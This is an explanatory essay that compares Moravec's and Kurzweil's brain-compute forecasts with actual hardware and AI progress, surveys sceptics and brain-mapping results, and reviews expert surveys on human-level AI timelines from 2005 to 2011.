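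In 2020 the chip maker Nvidia released a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3080, at $699. Its rated peak is about 3 × 10^13 operations a second on 32-bit numbers and between 6 × 10^13 and 1.2 × 10^14 on 16-bit numbers, depending on how precisely the card keeps its running totals. The RTX 5080, released in 2025 at $999, is rated at about 5.6 × 10^13 on 32-bit numbers and between 1.1 × 10^14 and 2.3 × 10^14 on 16-bit numbers. A complete computer costs more than its graphics card, but $1,000 when Moravec was writing was worth about $1,600 in 2020.

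With 16-bit numbers, home computers reached Moravec's 10^14 in the first half of the 2020s. With 32-bit numbers, the RTX 5080 provides a little over half of that. This may be too strict a test, because Moravec counted computer instructions, and an older computer needed several instructions for one piece of arithmetic. Grace used a conversion based on the measured performance of past computers and found that Moravec's 100 million MIPS corresponds to only about 3 × 10^13 arithmetic operations a second. The 2020 card meets that even with 32-bit numbers, so Moravec was right about speed both by Grace's conversion and by the 16-bit measure.

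Moravec was wrong about memory. He thought a machine would need about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, the ratio computers had always had. He found the same ratio in the brain by allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes in total. The RTX 5080 has 16,000 megabytes, about one six-thousandth as much. Speed had grown far faster than memory, so a home computer of 2025 could match his estimate of the brain's speed but not of its memory. It isn't clear how much this matters, since a program might not need a byte for every synapse. But Carlsmith warned that a computer with enough speed could still lack the memory, or the ability to move data quickly enough, to do what a brain does.

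Kurzweil's $1,000 computer did not arrive on time. In 2020, the RTX 3080 graphics card gave about 1.7 × 10^14 operations a second per $1,000, about one-sixtieth of the 10^16 that Kurzweil had specified. Even that figure uses the card's highest 16-bit rating and leaves out the price of the rest of the computer. The chips that researchers used in data centres were worse value. Carlsmith's example from that year, Nvidia's V100, performed up to 10^14 operations a second for about $10,000, or one-thousandth of Kurzweil's figure per $1,000.

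Prices since then have not made up the difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, calculated how much performance AI chip buyers got for their money in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. To compare chips with different precisions, it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. By the end of 2025 the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 of these "bit-operations" a second. For 16-bit numbers that is about 9 × 10^13 operations a second for $1,000, less than a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. His formula gives about 10^17 for the same date, more than a thousand times what buyers got.

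That average reflects Nvidia's high profit margins, and Epoch counted only the chips, not the servers around them. The best value in its data was a Google chip, at about 2.2 × 10^14 operations a second per $1,000, but that figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and others could not buy the chip at that price. Performance per dollar had been doubling every 1.7 years since 2023. If that rate continues, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations a second in about 2037, about 17 years later than Kurzweil predicted. It would buy 10^15, the amount Carlsmith thought would probably be enough, in about 2032.

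Kurzweil missed mainly because computing prices never fell as quickly as he expected. He had assumed that performance per dollar would double about every 12 months, with the doubling time getting shorter. In Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar on 32-bit numbers doubled about every two and a half years. For the chips that researchers used for AI, it doubled every 2.1 years, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

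Moravec's date held despite this slower pace only because the type of chip changed. At one doubling every two and a half years, starting from the desktops of 1999, his machine would not have arrived until about 2040. But with the move from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, and then to shorter numbers, performance for the money doubled about every 15 to 19 months over the whole period. Kurzweil had foreseen part of this, since he used the video-game chips of his day as an example of what specialised hardware could do. Not every program benefits, however, because graphics chips reach their rated speeds only when they can do the same calculation on many numbers at once.

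### Running a mind and training one

Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of brain-equivalent computing cover what a machine needs to run a finished program, but leave out the computing needed to produce it. Engineers give a modern AI system its abilities by running it on huge numbers of examples and adjusting it slightly after each batch. This training takes far more computing than using the system once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

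A person's upbringing gives a rough idea of how much computing a human-level machine might need to learn. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that does between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second does between 10^23 and 10^25 in that time. A computer that matched the brain's speed and learned as efficiently as a person would still take thirty years to train.

Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, and then copy the results into every machine. At a thousand times the brain's speed, thirty years of experience takes eleven days. This required a computer capable of 10^17 operations a second, and Fugaku had passed that by 2020. So if machines learned as efficiently as people, training would not have delayed his date.

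Current methods seem to need much more computing than a human upbringing does. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. That is twice the top of the range for a human upbringing and 200 times the bottom, yet GPT-4 fell far short of doing everything people do with their minds. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10^26. Either the brain does more computing than these estimates allow, or AI systems learn less from each operation. The thirty-year sum also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain. A home computer running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would need more than 6,000 years to repeat GPT-4's training. To finish in three months, a company would need about 25,000 times the power of that computer, rather than the thousand times Moravec had suggested.

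Companies could train such systems because they were willing to spend far more than Moravec expected. He had written that AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable." By Epoch's figures, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Those chips had a combined rated speed equal to about 50 million human brains, by Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. His point about copying helps explain the spending. A company that can copy a trained system for any number of customers can recover the cost of a very expensive computer, even if a single artificial worker would not be worth the price.

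Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, revised the method to account for training in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She used brain estimates like Carlsmith's to judge how large a system might have to be, then estimated how much computing it would take to train one. Her date depended on when someone could afford the training, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. She assumed that the computing a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, close to the rate Epoch later measured. She gave a 50% chance that AI capable of transforming the economy would arrive by about 2050.

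Cotra's approach made the uncertainty much more visible. Her lowest starting point was the computing a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 operations, and her highest was all the computing done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41. At two and a half years per doubling, falling hardware prices alone would take about 140 years to cover the 56 doublings between those figures.

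## Why did they expect the software to follow, and what did sceptics answer?

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program that makes it intelligent. Moravec thought researchers would work out such programs once they had machines fast enough to try them on, while Kurzweil expected engineers to find the brain's methods by scanning it. Sceptics answered that faster chips do not bring new ideas and that nobody understood the brain well enough to copy it. They were right about the brain, but companies built the AI systems of the 2020s without copying it, using an approach close to what Moravec had described in 1998.

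### Waiting for faster machines

By the late 1990s AI had disappointed people for half a century, and Moravec had to explain why the next few decades should go better. He answered that for thirty of those years, from 1960 to 1990, the typical AI program had kept running at about 1 MIPS while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. Funding had shrunk and the number of research groups had grown, so each group bought a cheaper machine instead of a faster one. A computer that ran at roughly 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars in the 1960s and $1,000 in 1990.

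After 1990 researchers no longer needed cheaper computers, and the speed available to AI programs began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. The extra speed brought new abilities. In Moravec's own field, robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Finding objects in a cluttered scene seemed to need about 10,000 MIPS. Researchers had already shown that this was possible by running 10-MIPS computers for an hour on a task that a robot would have to finish in a few seconds.

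Faster computers also changed how people wrote programs. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs learned everything that way. Moravec expected learning to matter more as programs grew, because large programs have too many settings to adjust by hand. He thought the brain had the same problem. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so experience must supply most of the detail.

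This history fits Moravec's argument but doesn't prove it, because researchers also had new ideas and more data after 1990. His best evidence is computer chess, where programmers had access to big machines throughout the lean years and their programs kept improving. Even there, he gave some of the credit to "a handful of good ideas", though more to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

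Moravec did say what would prove him wrong. In his 2008 Scientific American article, he wrote that if computers matched the power of a whole brain and robots still could not acquire some human or animal skill, then brains must have an ability that computers lack. He saw no evidence of such an ability. Home computers reached his figure for the brain's speed in the early 2020s, so this test has begun. But he set no time limit, so a defender can always say that nobody has written the right program yet.

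### Copying the brain

Kurzweil thought software mattered more than processing power. In Scientific American he mentioned artificial neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, as one way to produce it. But he expected engineers to ultimately "reverse-engineer the human brain". The most immediate way was to freeze a brain at the point of death, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection. Later, better scanners might record them from outside the skull, or microscopic robots might do so from inside the blood vessels. He expected complete maps of the brain's computationally relevant features by the 2020s.

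He pointed to the Human Genome Project to show that this was realistic. At the speed of the 1980s, reading the genome would have taken thousands of years, but the speed doubled every year and the project finished in 2003. The comparison supports his forecast for scanning better than his forecast for software. The project's goal was to record the genome, and more than twenty years later biologists were still working out what much of it does. Engineers who want to borrow the brain's methods need to know what its parts do as well as where they are.

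One way round this is to copy a brain without understanding it. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). A laboratory would image one preserved brain at a resolution of about five nanometres, fine enough to follow its thinnest nerve fibres. Software would then turn the images into a list of cells and connections, with the type of each cell and the strength of each connection, and a computer would simulate them together. The builders would need to know how each type of cell behaves, but not how billions of cells produce a thought.

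Sandberg and Bostrom didn't know how much detail the simulation would need, so their estimates of the computing power ranged widely. If simulating the electrical behaviour of the cells was enough, they thought a human emulation should be possible before mid-century. Their date is later than Kurzweil's, and their forecast is more careful because it includes intermediate steps that anyone can check, from a worm to an insect to a small mammal.

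### Steady work and new ideas

Armstrong and Sotala separate forecasts that rely on "grind", meaning hard work and money, from forecasts that rely on insight. People are fairly good at predicting steady work. Video game makers often miss their release dates, but not usually by an absurd amount. Nobody can say when a mathematician will have the idea that settles a famous problem. AI is even harder to forecast, because forecasters don't know what the missing ideas are.

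Armstrong and Sotala complained that many forecasters argued "Moore's law hence AI" and simply assumed that everything besides the hardware would also take only steady work. They considered emulation one of the few cases in which someone had argued convincingly for that assumption.

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, had made a similar complaint from experience. He accepted that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, but he denied that software was keeping up. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster in every respect, yet it took all night.

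Lanier argued that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work, and that the parts of a computer improve at different rates, so a disk's capacity can grow faster than the machine's ability to read it. He added that large programs fill up with old code that fits badly with the new, and that software tends to break completely when something unexpected happens. He saw no sign that Moore's law could overcome these problems without new intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee. In *Postscript Re*, written the same month, he disputed Kurzweil's belief that such achievements were inevitably speeding up.

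Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that a neural network might grow large and fast enough to have a moment of insight and rewrite its own operating system. He replied that the parts of a system that change quickly never change much. His example was germs, which soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

Lanier's evidence came mostly from programs that people write line by line. He conceded only briefly that speech recognition and translation had improved. Speech recognition was one of Moravec's main examples of a program that learns, the kind of software that later mattered most. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon trained its speech recognition system, Sphinx II, on hundreds of hours of recorded speech.

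In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to carrying trends from one field into another. He pointed out that Moore's law had worked partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it, while progress in cognitive science had no such plan behind it. His example was controlling computers with brain signals. People could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006, so enthusiasts expected the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending each bit took great concentration, and that avoiding this would require much more knowledge of how particular thoughts relate to processes in the brain.

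In 2023 two research groups in California reported implants that turned the attempted speech of paralysed people into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was therefore too optimistic, though not absurd. Users only had to try to speak, and a neural network trained on recordings of their brain activity decoded the signals. The researchers did not first need the full theory of thought that Nordmann had considered necessary.

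### Too little knowledge of the brain

Nordmann's article appeared in a June 2008 special issue on the singularity from IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers. Few of the contributors thought machine intelligence was impossible. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the issue's introduction, accepts that a machine could in principle do everything a brain does but rejects a timetable of 25 years as far too short. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also expected powerful AI, but argued in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008) that it would develop gradually alongside people and not in a sudden "big bang".

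Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, neuroscientists who themselves built detailed simulations of the cortex, gave the best argument against copying the brain. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), they wrote that scientists had mapped the complete wiring of a roundworm's nervous system by 1986, but more than twenty years later nobody had a working model of how it functioned. The worm has only 302 nerve cells and about 6,000 chemical connections. A human brain has some 300 million times as many nerve cells, and the strengths of its connections constantly change. Koch and Tononi did not expect brain simulations to show anyone how to build a conscious machine within the next few decades.

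These sceptics thought it more plausible to start with a simplified architecture, loosely modelled on a mammal's brain, and let it develop from there. One of their examples was the work of Tomaso Poggio at MIT, whose layered networks of neuron-like units learned to sort photographs into categories as well as the best conventional programs. The networks were still fragile, and one that worked under New England's cloudy skies did worse in southern California's sunshine. But the next decade's successes came from layered networks that learn from examples, so the sceptics were pointing in a better direction than Kurzweil.

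The most widely discussed attack came three years later from Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft and founder of a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) wrote that Kurzweil's schedule would need "a massive acceleration" in our understanding of every part of the brain. They expected progress to slow instead, because each discovery about the brain revealed more variation to explain. They called this the "complexity brake", in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

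They also did not think that a perfect map would be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird, whose flight an engineer could not simulate from its complete anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, answered that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand, which is the idea behind whole brain emulation. The roundworm counts against this idea, because its map recorded which cells were connected but not how strongly or what each connection did, and a simulation needs both.

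In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only an old essay and seemed not to have read the book. One of his two substantial replies was that software had improved faster than hardware on at least some problems. He cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. The example is good evidence that software can improve, but the programmers knew exactly what a solution to the planning problem looked like, and nobody could define intelligence so precisely.

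His other reply used the genome much as Moravec had. It compresses to only about 50 million bytes, so he argued that the brain's design must consist largely of patterns that repeat many times, and engineers would not have to decode each part separately. The genome's size limits how much information the design contains, but a short description can still be very hard to understand. The roundworm's genome is smaller than ours, and nobody had learned from it how the worm's 302 neurons work.

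AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out the argument in steps. Software as capable as a person could come from understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. To rule out human-level AI by 2045, Allen and Greaves had to rule out all three routes. Their argument against building it from scratch was that AI programs remained narrow and brittle, and this turned out to be the weakest part of their case.

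### How far brain mapping had got by 2025

Brain mapping made real progress after 2008 but was still very far from covering a human brain. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. It came 38 years after a comparable map of a worm's nervous system.

The largest pieces of mammal brain researchers had mapped at this level of detail were each about a cubic millimetre. In May 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one from a human cortex. Surgeons had removed the tissue from a woman with epilepsy, and the team cut it into more than 5,000 slices. The sample contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a similar volume of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and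 more than 500 million connections. Its researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos.

A human brain has a volume of about 1.5 million cubic millimetres. Images of all of it at the resolution of the 2024 sample would fill about two trillion gigabytes. To get from one cubic millimetre in 2024 to a whole brain by the end of 2030, the mapped volume would have to double about every four months. Kurzweil thought a map could leave out many of the connections, because much of the brain's wiring is redundant, so his target is somewhat easier. His deadline for the maps has not passed, but his forecast of working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s failed.

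A map can do more than the bird comparison suggests. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring into a simulation that treated every neuron as the same simple unit. When they activated the simulated cells that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and help the fly start feeding. So wiring alone explains some behaviour, at least short reflex-like actions, but it does not yet explain everything an animal does. In 2025, nearly forty years after scientists mapped the roundworm's wiring, nobody had a simulation that reproduced all of the worm's behaviour.

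These results support the sceptics' view of how hard the brain is to copy. They also show that even steady work can't be predicted more reliably than its funding. Emulation may well need only better microscopes, more computing and a lot of patient checking, but these all take money, and governments and foundations spent far less on mapping brains than companies spent on AI.

### The software that did arrive

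In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. They had trained it for five or six days on 1.2 million labelled images, using two graphics cards made for video games. Its best version made errors on about 15% of the test images, while the runner-up made errors on 26%. Most of their method dated from the 1980s. They added some useful improvements, but it worked mainly because they had enough computing power and examples.

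Moravec had described similar cases in 1998, when he wrote of "seeds long ago alleged barren" that were suddenly sprouting. Later language systems also fit his account, because they learn nearly all they know from data, and companies train and copy them much as he expected manufacturers to do with robots.

Some older neuroscience did contribute. The Toronto network belonged to a family of networks whose layered design came partly from recordings of the visual cortex of cats around 1960. The high-resolution scans Kurzweil was counting on played almost no part. He had named neural networks as a possible route in his article, but his forecast depended on the scans.

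The new systems met some of the sceptics' challenges. Koch and Tononi had proposed showing a machine a still from the film *Repo Man*, in which a man with a gun faces another man with raised arms in front of shelves of bottles. They argued that a machine as conscious as a person should recognise a liquor-store robbery. They correctly predicted that programs would soon label thousands of common objects, but they thought such a program would not recognise the robbery unless someone explicitly wrote in the rule. By 2023, systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 could explain what was happening in many photographs without such a rule. This falls short of the full test, which requires a machine to match people on every possible scene, and it leaves open whether such a system is conscious.

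Allen's own example was that a person can infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. In a 2011 forum discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, one commenter guessed that by the time a machine could make such an inference, full human-level AI would not be far off. Language models were making such inferences by the early 2020s, while they still lacked many other human abilities. The kind of common sense that people put into words was easier for machines to acquire than either Allen or his critic had supposed.

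Researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind found in 2022 that a larger language model needs proportionally more training data to make good use of its size. A model ten times as large therefore takes about a hundred times as much computing to train. Lanier was right to warn about this kind of overhead, which his opponents tended to ignore. Moore's law alone could not have provided the extra computing, so companies spent more to get it.

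### How much credit faster machines deserve

Moravec's argument explains why neural networks failed for so long and then succeeded. It explains less of what happened afterwards, when new ideas and more computing arrived together. The most important new idea was probably the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and nearly all large language models have since used. Epoch AI studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. It found that growth in computing contributed even more to the models' improvement.

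These figures weaken the distinction between steady work and new ideas. One great insight is unpredictable, but hundreds of smaller ones from thousands of researchers can add up to a fairly smooth trend. Forecasts from the 2020s are therefore better founded than those of the 2000s. Nobody in 2005 could have measured such a trend for general AI, because nobody knew which kind of program would succeed. Moravec and Kurzweil assumed that the software would come in time, but had no way to calculate when.

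Moravec also left out how much progress depends on the supply of examples to learn from. He imagined human abilities as a landscape that flooded as computers improved. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands and chess in the foothills, while movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks that would flood last. Machines learned to hold a conversation well before they could work reliably in an unfamiliar kitchen, an order that a forecast based only on computer speed could not have predicted. Conversation probably came first partly because the internet contained trillions of words to learn from and nothing comparable for hand movements.

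In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that comparisons with the brain cannot show when AI will arrive. The essay criticised Moravec's method and Cotra's newer version of it. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year when engineers manage to supply a computer with 20 watts. A machine that works differently from a brain will use different amounts of everything, including computation, and the computation it needs will fall as its designers learn more. Yudkowsky still expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra's central estimate of about 2050.

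Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, replied later that month. He agreed that the method could not pick out the right year, but he valued it for the rough limits it set. If existing training methods could produce human-level AI given enough computing power, then the year when that much power became affordable was a reasonable guess at the late end of the range, and any cleverer method would make the date earlier. The comparison with brains also helped explain why earlier AI had been so limited, since most of it had used far less computing power than even a small animal's brain.

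Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about exact dates. GPT-4 still fell short of a person after more computation than a human upbringing probably involves. But the watts comparison goes too far, because more computation and data have repeatedly made neural networks more capable since 2012, while more electricity doesn't make a computer more intelligent. Karnofsky's limits depend on that trend continuing until machines match people, which can't be determined from the brain or the price of chips.

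## What did surveys of researchers find in the 2000s?

Between 2005 and January 2011, several people surveyed five groups of experts about when human-level AI would arrive. In four of the groups, the median answers ranged from about 2040 to 2085. Most of the fifth group chose "more than fifty years" or "never". People trying to build AGI came closest to 2030, but even their median date for a machine that could pass the Turing test was 2040.

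Nobody in this period surveyed a representative sample of AI researchers. The respondents were people who happened to be at a conference, had written for a particular series of reports or had answered a request online. The table gives the five results, with the 1972 poll of computer scientists for comparison. The events that respondents were forecasting differed a good deal between surveys, as the question wordings listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) show.

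| Survey | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists in or near AI | A computer with adult human-level intelligence | Median of fifty years, or 2022 |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on new technologies | The means to build a machine equivalent to the brain | Median of 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at an AI conference | Machines that can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than fifty years, 41% never |
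| Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | AI passes the Turing test | 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Oxford, January 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | A machine that can replace people in virtually all mental work | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |

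For AGI-09 and Oxford, each year is the median of the dates that respondents gave for that level of probability.

### Scientists outside the AGI movement

William Bainbridge, a sociologist at the US National Science Foundation, obtained the latest date, a median of 2085. He surveyed 26 contributors to reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science might combine. Among other things, he asked them when the computing power and scientific knowledge would exist to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The results are in an appendix to *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2005).

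The event is close to the one Kurzweil expected by the end of the 2020s, but the two dates are 56 years apart. Bainbridge's wording should, if anything, have led to earlier answers, because people know how to build a machine before they build it. But few of the 26 worked in AI. AI Impacts looked up some contributors to what appears to be one of the reports and found a director at the National Science Foundation, a member of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and someone from HP's laboratories. These people know how slowly research programmes can move, but most of them probably had no special knowledge of AI.

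The vote at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in July 2006, came closer to a poll of established AI researchers. The conference took place fifty years after the summer workshop there that launched the field. Moor (2006) wrote in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* that one of its aims was to project where AI was going. The attendees included all the living participants of the 1956 workshop, many other prominent researchers, a few theoreticians and a group of graduate students with DARPA funding. They used wireless handsets to vote on 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. The organisers did not publish the results but later passed them to Müller and Bostrom (2016), who printed a selection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

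One question asked for the earliest date at which machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The wording echoes the proposal for the 1956 workshop, which conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate any feature of intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "never", 50 chose more than fifty years and 14 chose 26 to 50 years. Only nine, or 7%, expected it within 25 years, or by 2031, even though asking for the earliest date should have favoured optimistic answers.

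Muehlhauser raised two doubts about this result, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats them. Many of the voters were probably students, and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. The other votes that Müller and Bostrom printed support the second doubt. Asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, only 15 of 110 voters said never. Thirteen fewer people voted on this question, but even if all thirteen had said never, the total would have been only 28. Quite a few voters must therefore have believed that scientists could learn enough to simulate human thought, but that machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence.

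Of the 73 people who did not vote "never", 50 expected the event to take more than fifty years, which would put it well after 2030. Most voters also doubted that brain research would move as quickly as Kurzweil expected. Only 25 of 89 thought that people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought within 25 years, including five who thought people already did.

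The voters at AI@50 were more cautious than the computer scientists polled in 1972. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, reported the 1972 poll in a few words and a graph, and AI Impacts (2015) found it unclear whether he had run it himself. The poll's median forecast was fifty years, but that figure is rough because the graph has no points between 20 and 50 years. The median at AI@50 was more than fifty years, with or without the "never" votes, so after 34 years the typical expert still expected to wait at least as long.

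### The people trying to build AGI

Bruce Klein, a futurist and entrepreneur, got earlier dates from a friendlier audience. He worked for Novamente, an AI company, and the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In August 2007 he asked online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, and 888 people replied. The median answer was between 2030 and 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* reports that roughly half of the respondents gave dates before 2050, so the median was near the end of that range, later than the famous forecasts of about 2030.

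This survey is weaker evidence than its number of replies suggests, because a larger sample does not correct for bias in who responds. AI Impacts could describe the respondents only as "friends" of an unspecified kind, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, called the sample "dominated by AI optimists".

The most detailed survey took place in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for people working towards AGI. Seth Baum, Ted Goertzel and Ben Goertzel organised the survey and published the results in a journal article, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), and in a shorter magazine version, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, had founded the company Klein worked for.

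Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics, six of them doctoral students. Eight more worked at independent AI organisations, information technology organisations or large corporations, and the other two were a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

The questionnaire covered four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as an American third-grader (a child of eight or nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing human level. For each milestone, respondents gave a best estimate and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that AI would reach it. Sandberg and Bostrom list the medians for three of the milestones, treating the best estimate as the 50% year.

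| Milestone | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade school work | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

Researchers did give a median forecast of 2030, but for a machine that could do a child's school work. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the machine would only have to pass an online third-grade test. One respondent pointed out that better language processing might be enough to pass, without producing anything as intelligent as a third-grader.

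A large minority did expect a machine to pass the Turing test by about 2030. In a blog post named after the magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), one respondent read the article's chart as showing that 42% expected this in ten to twenty years, or roughly in the 2020s. That would be about nine of the 21, the strongest support for Kurzweil's date in any of these surveys.

### What the AGI researchers disagreed about

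Many respondents did not expect machines to reach the milestones in the order people do, which surprised Goertzel and colleagues. A person learns to hold a conversation decades before doing Nobel-quality science, if they ever do it. Respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last, or at the same time as another milestone, but disagreed on the order of the other three.

Some respondents thought it would be easier for a machine to win a Nobel Prize than to pass the Turing test. They reasoned that a machine clever enough to do great science would be recognizable as a machine in conversation unless it also learned to hide its abilities and imitate human irrationality and emotion. Such imitation would not help it do science, so nobody had a good reason to pay for it.

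This argument depends on a demanding version of the Turing test. The respondent who wrote the blog post was among those who made it, and he assumed that the judges would know enough about psychiatry, the brain and AI to expose a lesser mind fairly quickly. Others may have pictured an ordinary chat. According to AI Impacts, some participants asked which version to assume, and the organisers told them to imagine a one-hour test instead of a five-minute one, because a chatbot might trick its way through the shorter test. The median of 2040 therefore probably combines dates for tests of quite different difficulty.

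Respondents also estimated how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year, although a typing error reduced this to $1 billion in some cases. Most predictions moved by only a few years. Many respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable researchers, and one thought it needed better tools, which would take time to develop regardless of funding. Several pointed to well-funded projects that had followed a single approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme. Some expected the money to slow progress by turning scholars into administrators.

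Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were sincere, because the respondents themselves would have received the money. But the respondents seem to have underestimated how much money could help, since heavy spending on computing later did much to improve language models.

The researchers surveyed did not foresee which method would succeed. The questionnaire listed several technical approaches, including neural networks, but no single approach had strong support from more than a few respondents. Probability theory did best, and a strong majority preferred to combine many approaches. These researchers had thought about AGI more than almost anyone else, but like Moravec and Kurzweil, they had no way to calculate when the software would arrive.

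### The Oxford poll of January 2011

Sandberg and Bostrom ran a similar poll at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford on 16 January 2011. Thirty-five people, about 41% of the participants, returned the form. Eight worked in AI or robotics, eight in computer science or engineering, six in philosophy, and the rest in other academic fields or business. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including scientific creativity, common sense and social skills.

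The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. A quarter of the people who gave a date chose 2040 or earlier, and a quarter chose 2080 or later. Their answers ranged from 2030 to 3050, so none of them thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2030.

Müller and Bostrom report that many of the people at Oxford had also been at AGI-09, yet the Oxford median was ten years later than the AGI-09 median for the Turing test. Oxford's stricter definition may explain some of the difference. A machine that can do creative science is closer to the Nobel milestone, for which the AGI-09 median was 2045, only five years earlier than Oxford's. The groups differed more on the date for a 90% chance. The Oxford median was 2150, 50 years after the AGI-09 figure for Nobel-quality science.

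Announcing the result in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), Sandberg described a small study of a self-selected group that "doesn't prove anything in particular". The survey also asked whether IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5% chance, and it won. This was a reasonable answer, but one correct forecast a month ahead is very little evidence about forecasts forty years ahead.

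### Why the medians differ by decades

People closer to AGI research mostly gave earlier dates. AI Impacts suggests two reasons to expect a bias: people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But those who work on AGI also know the most about it, so their earlier dates might reflect knowledge as well as optimism.

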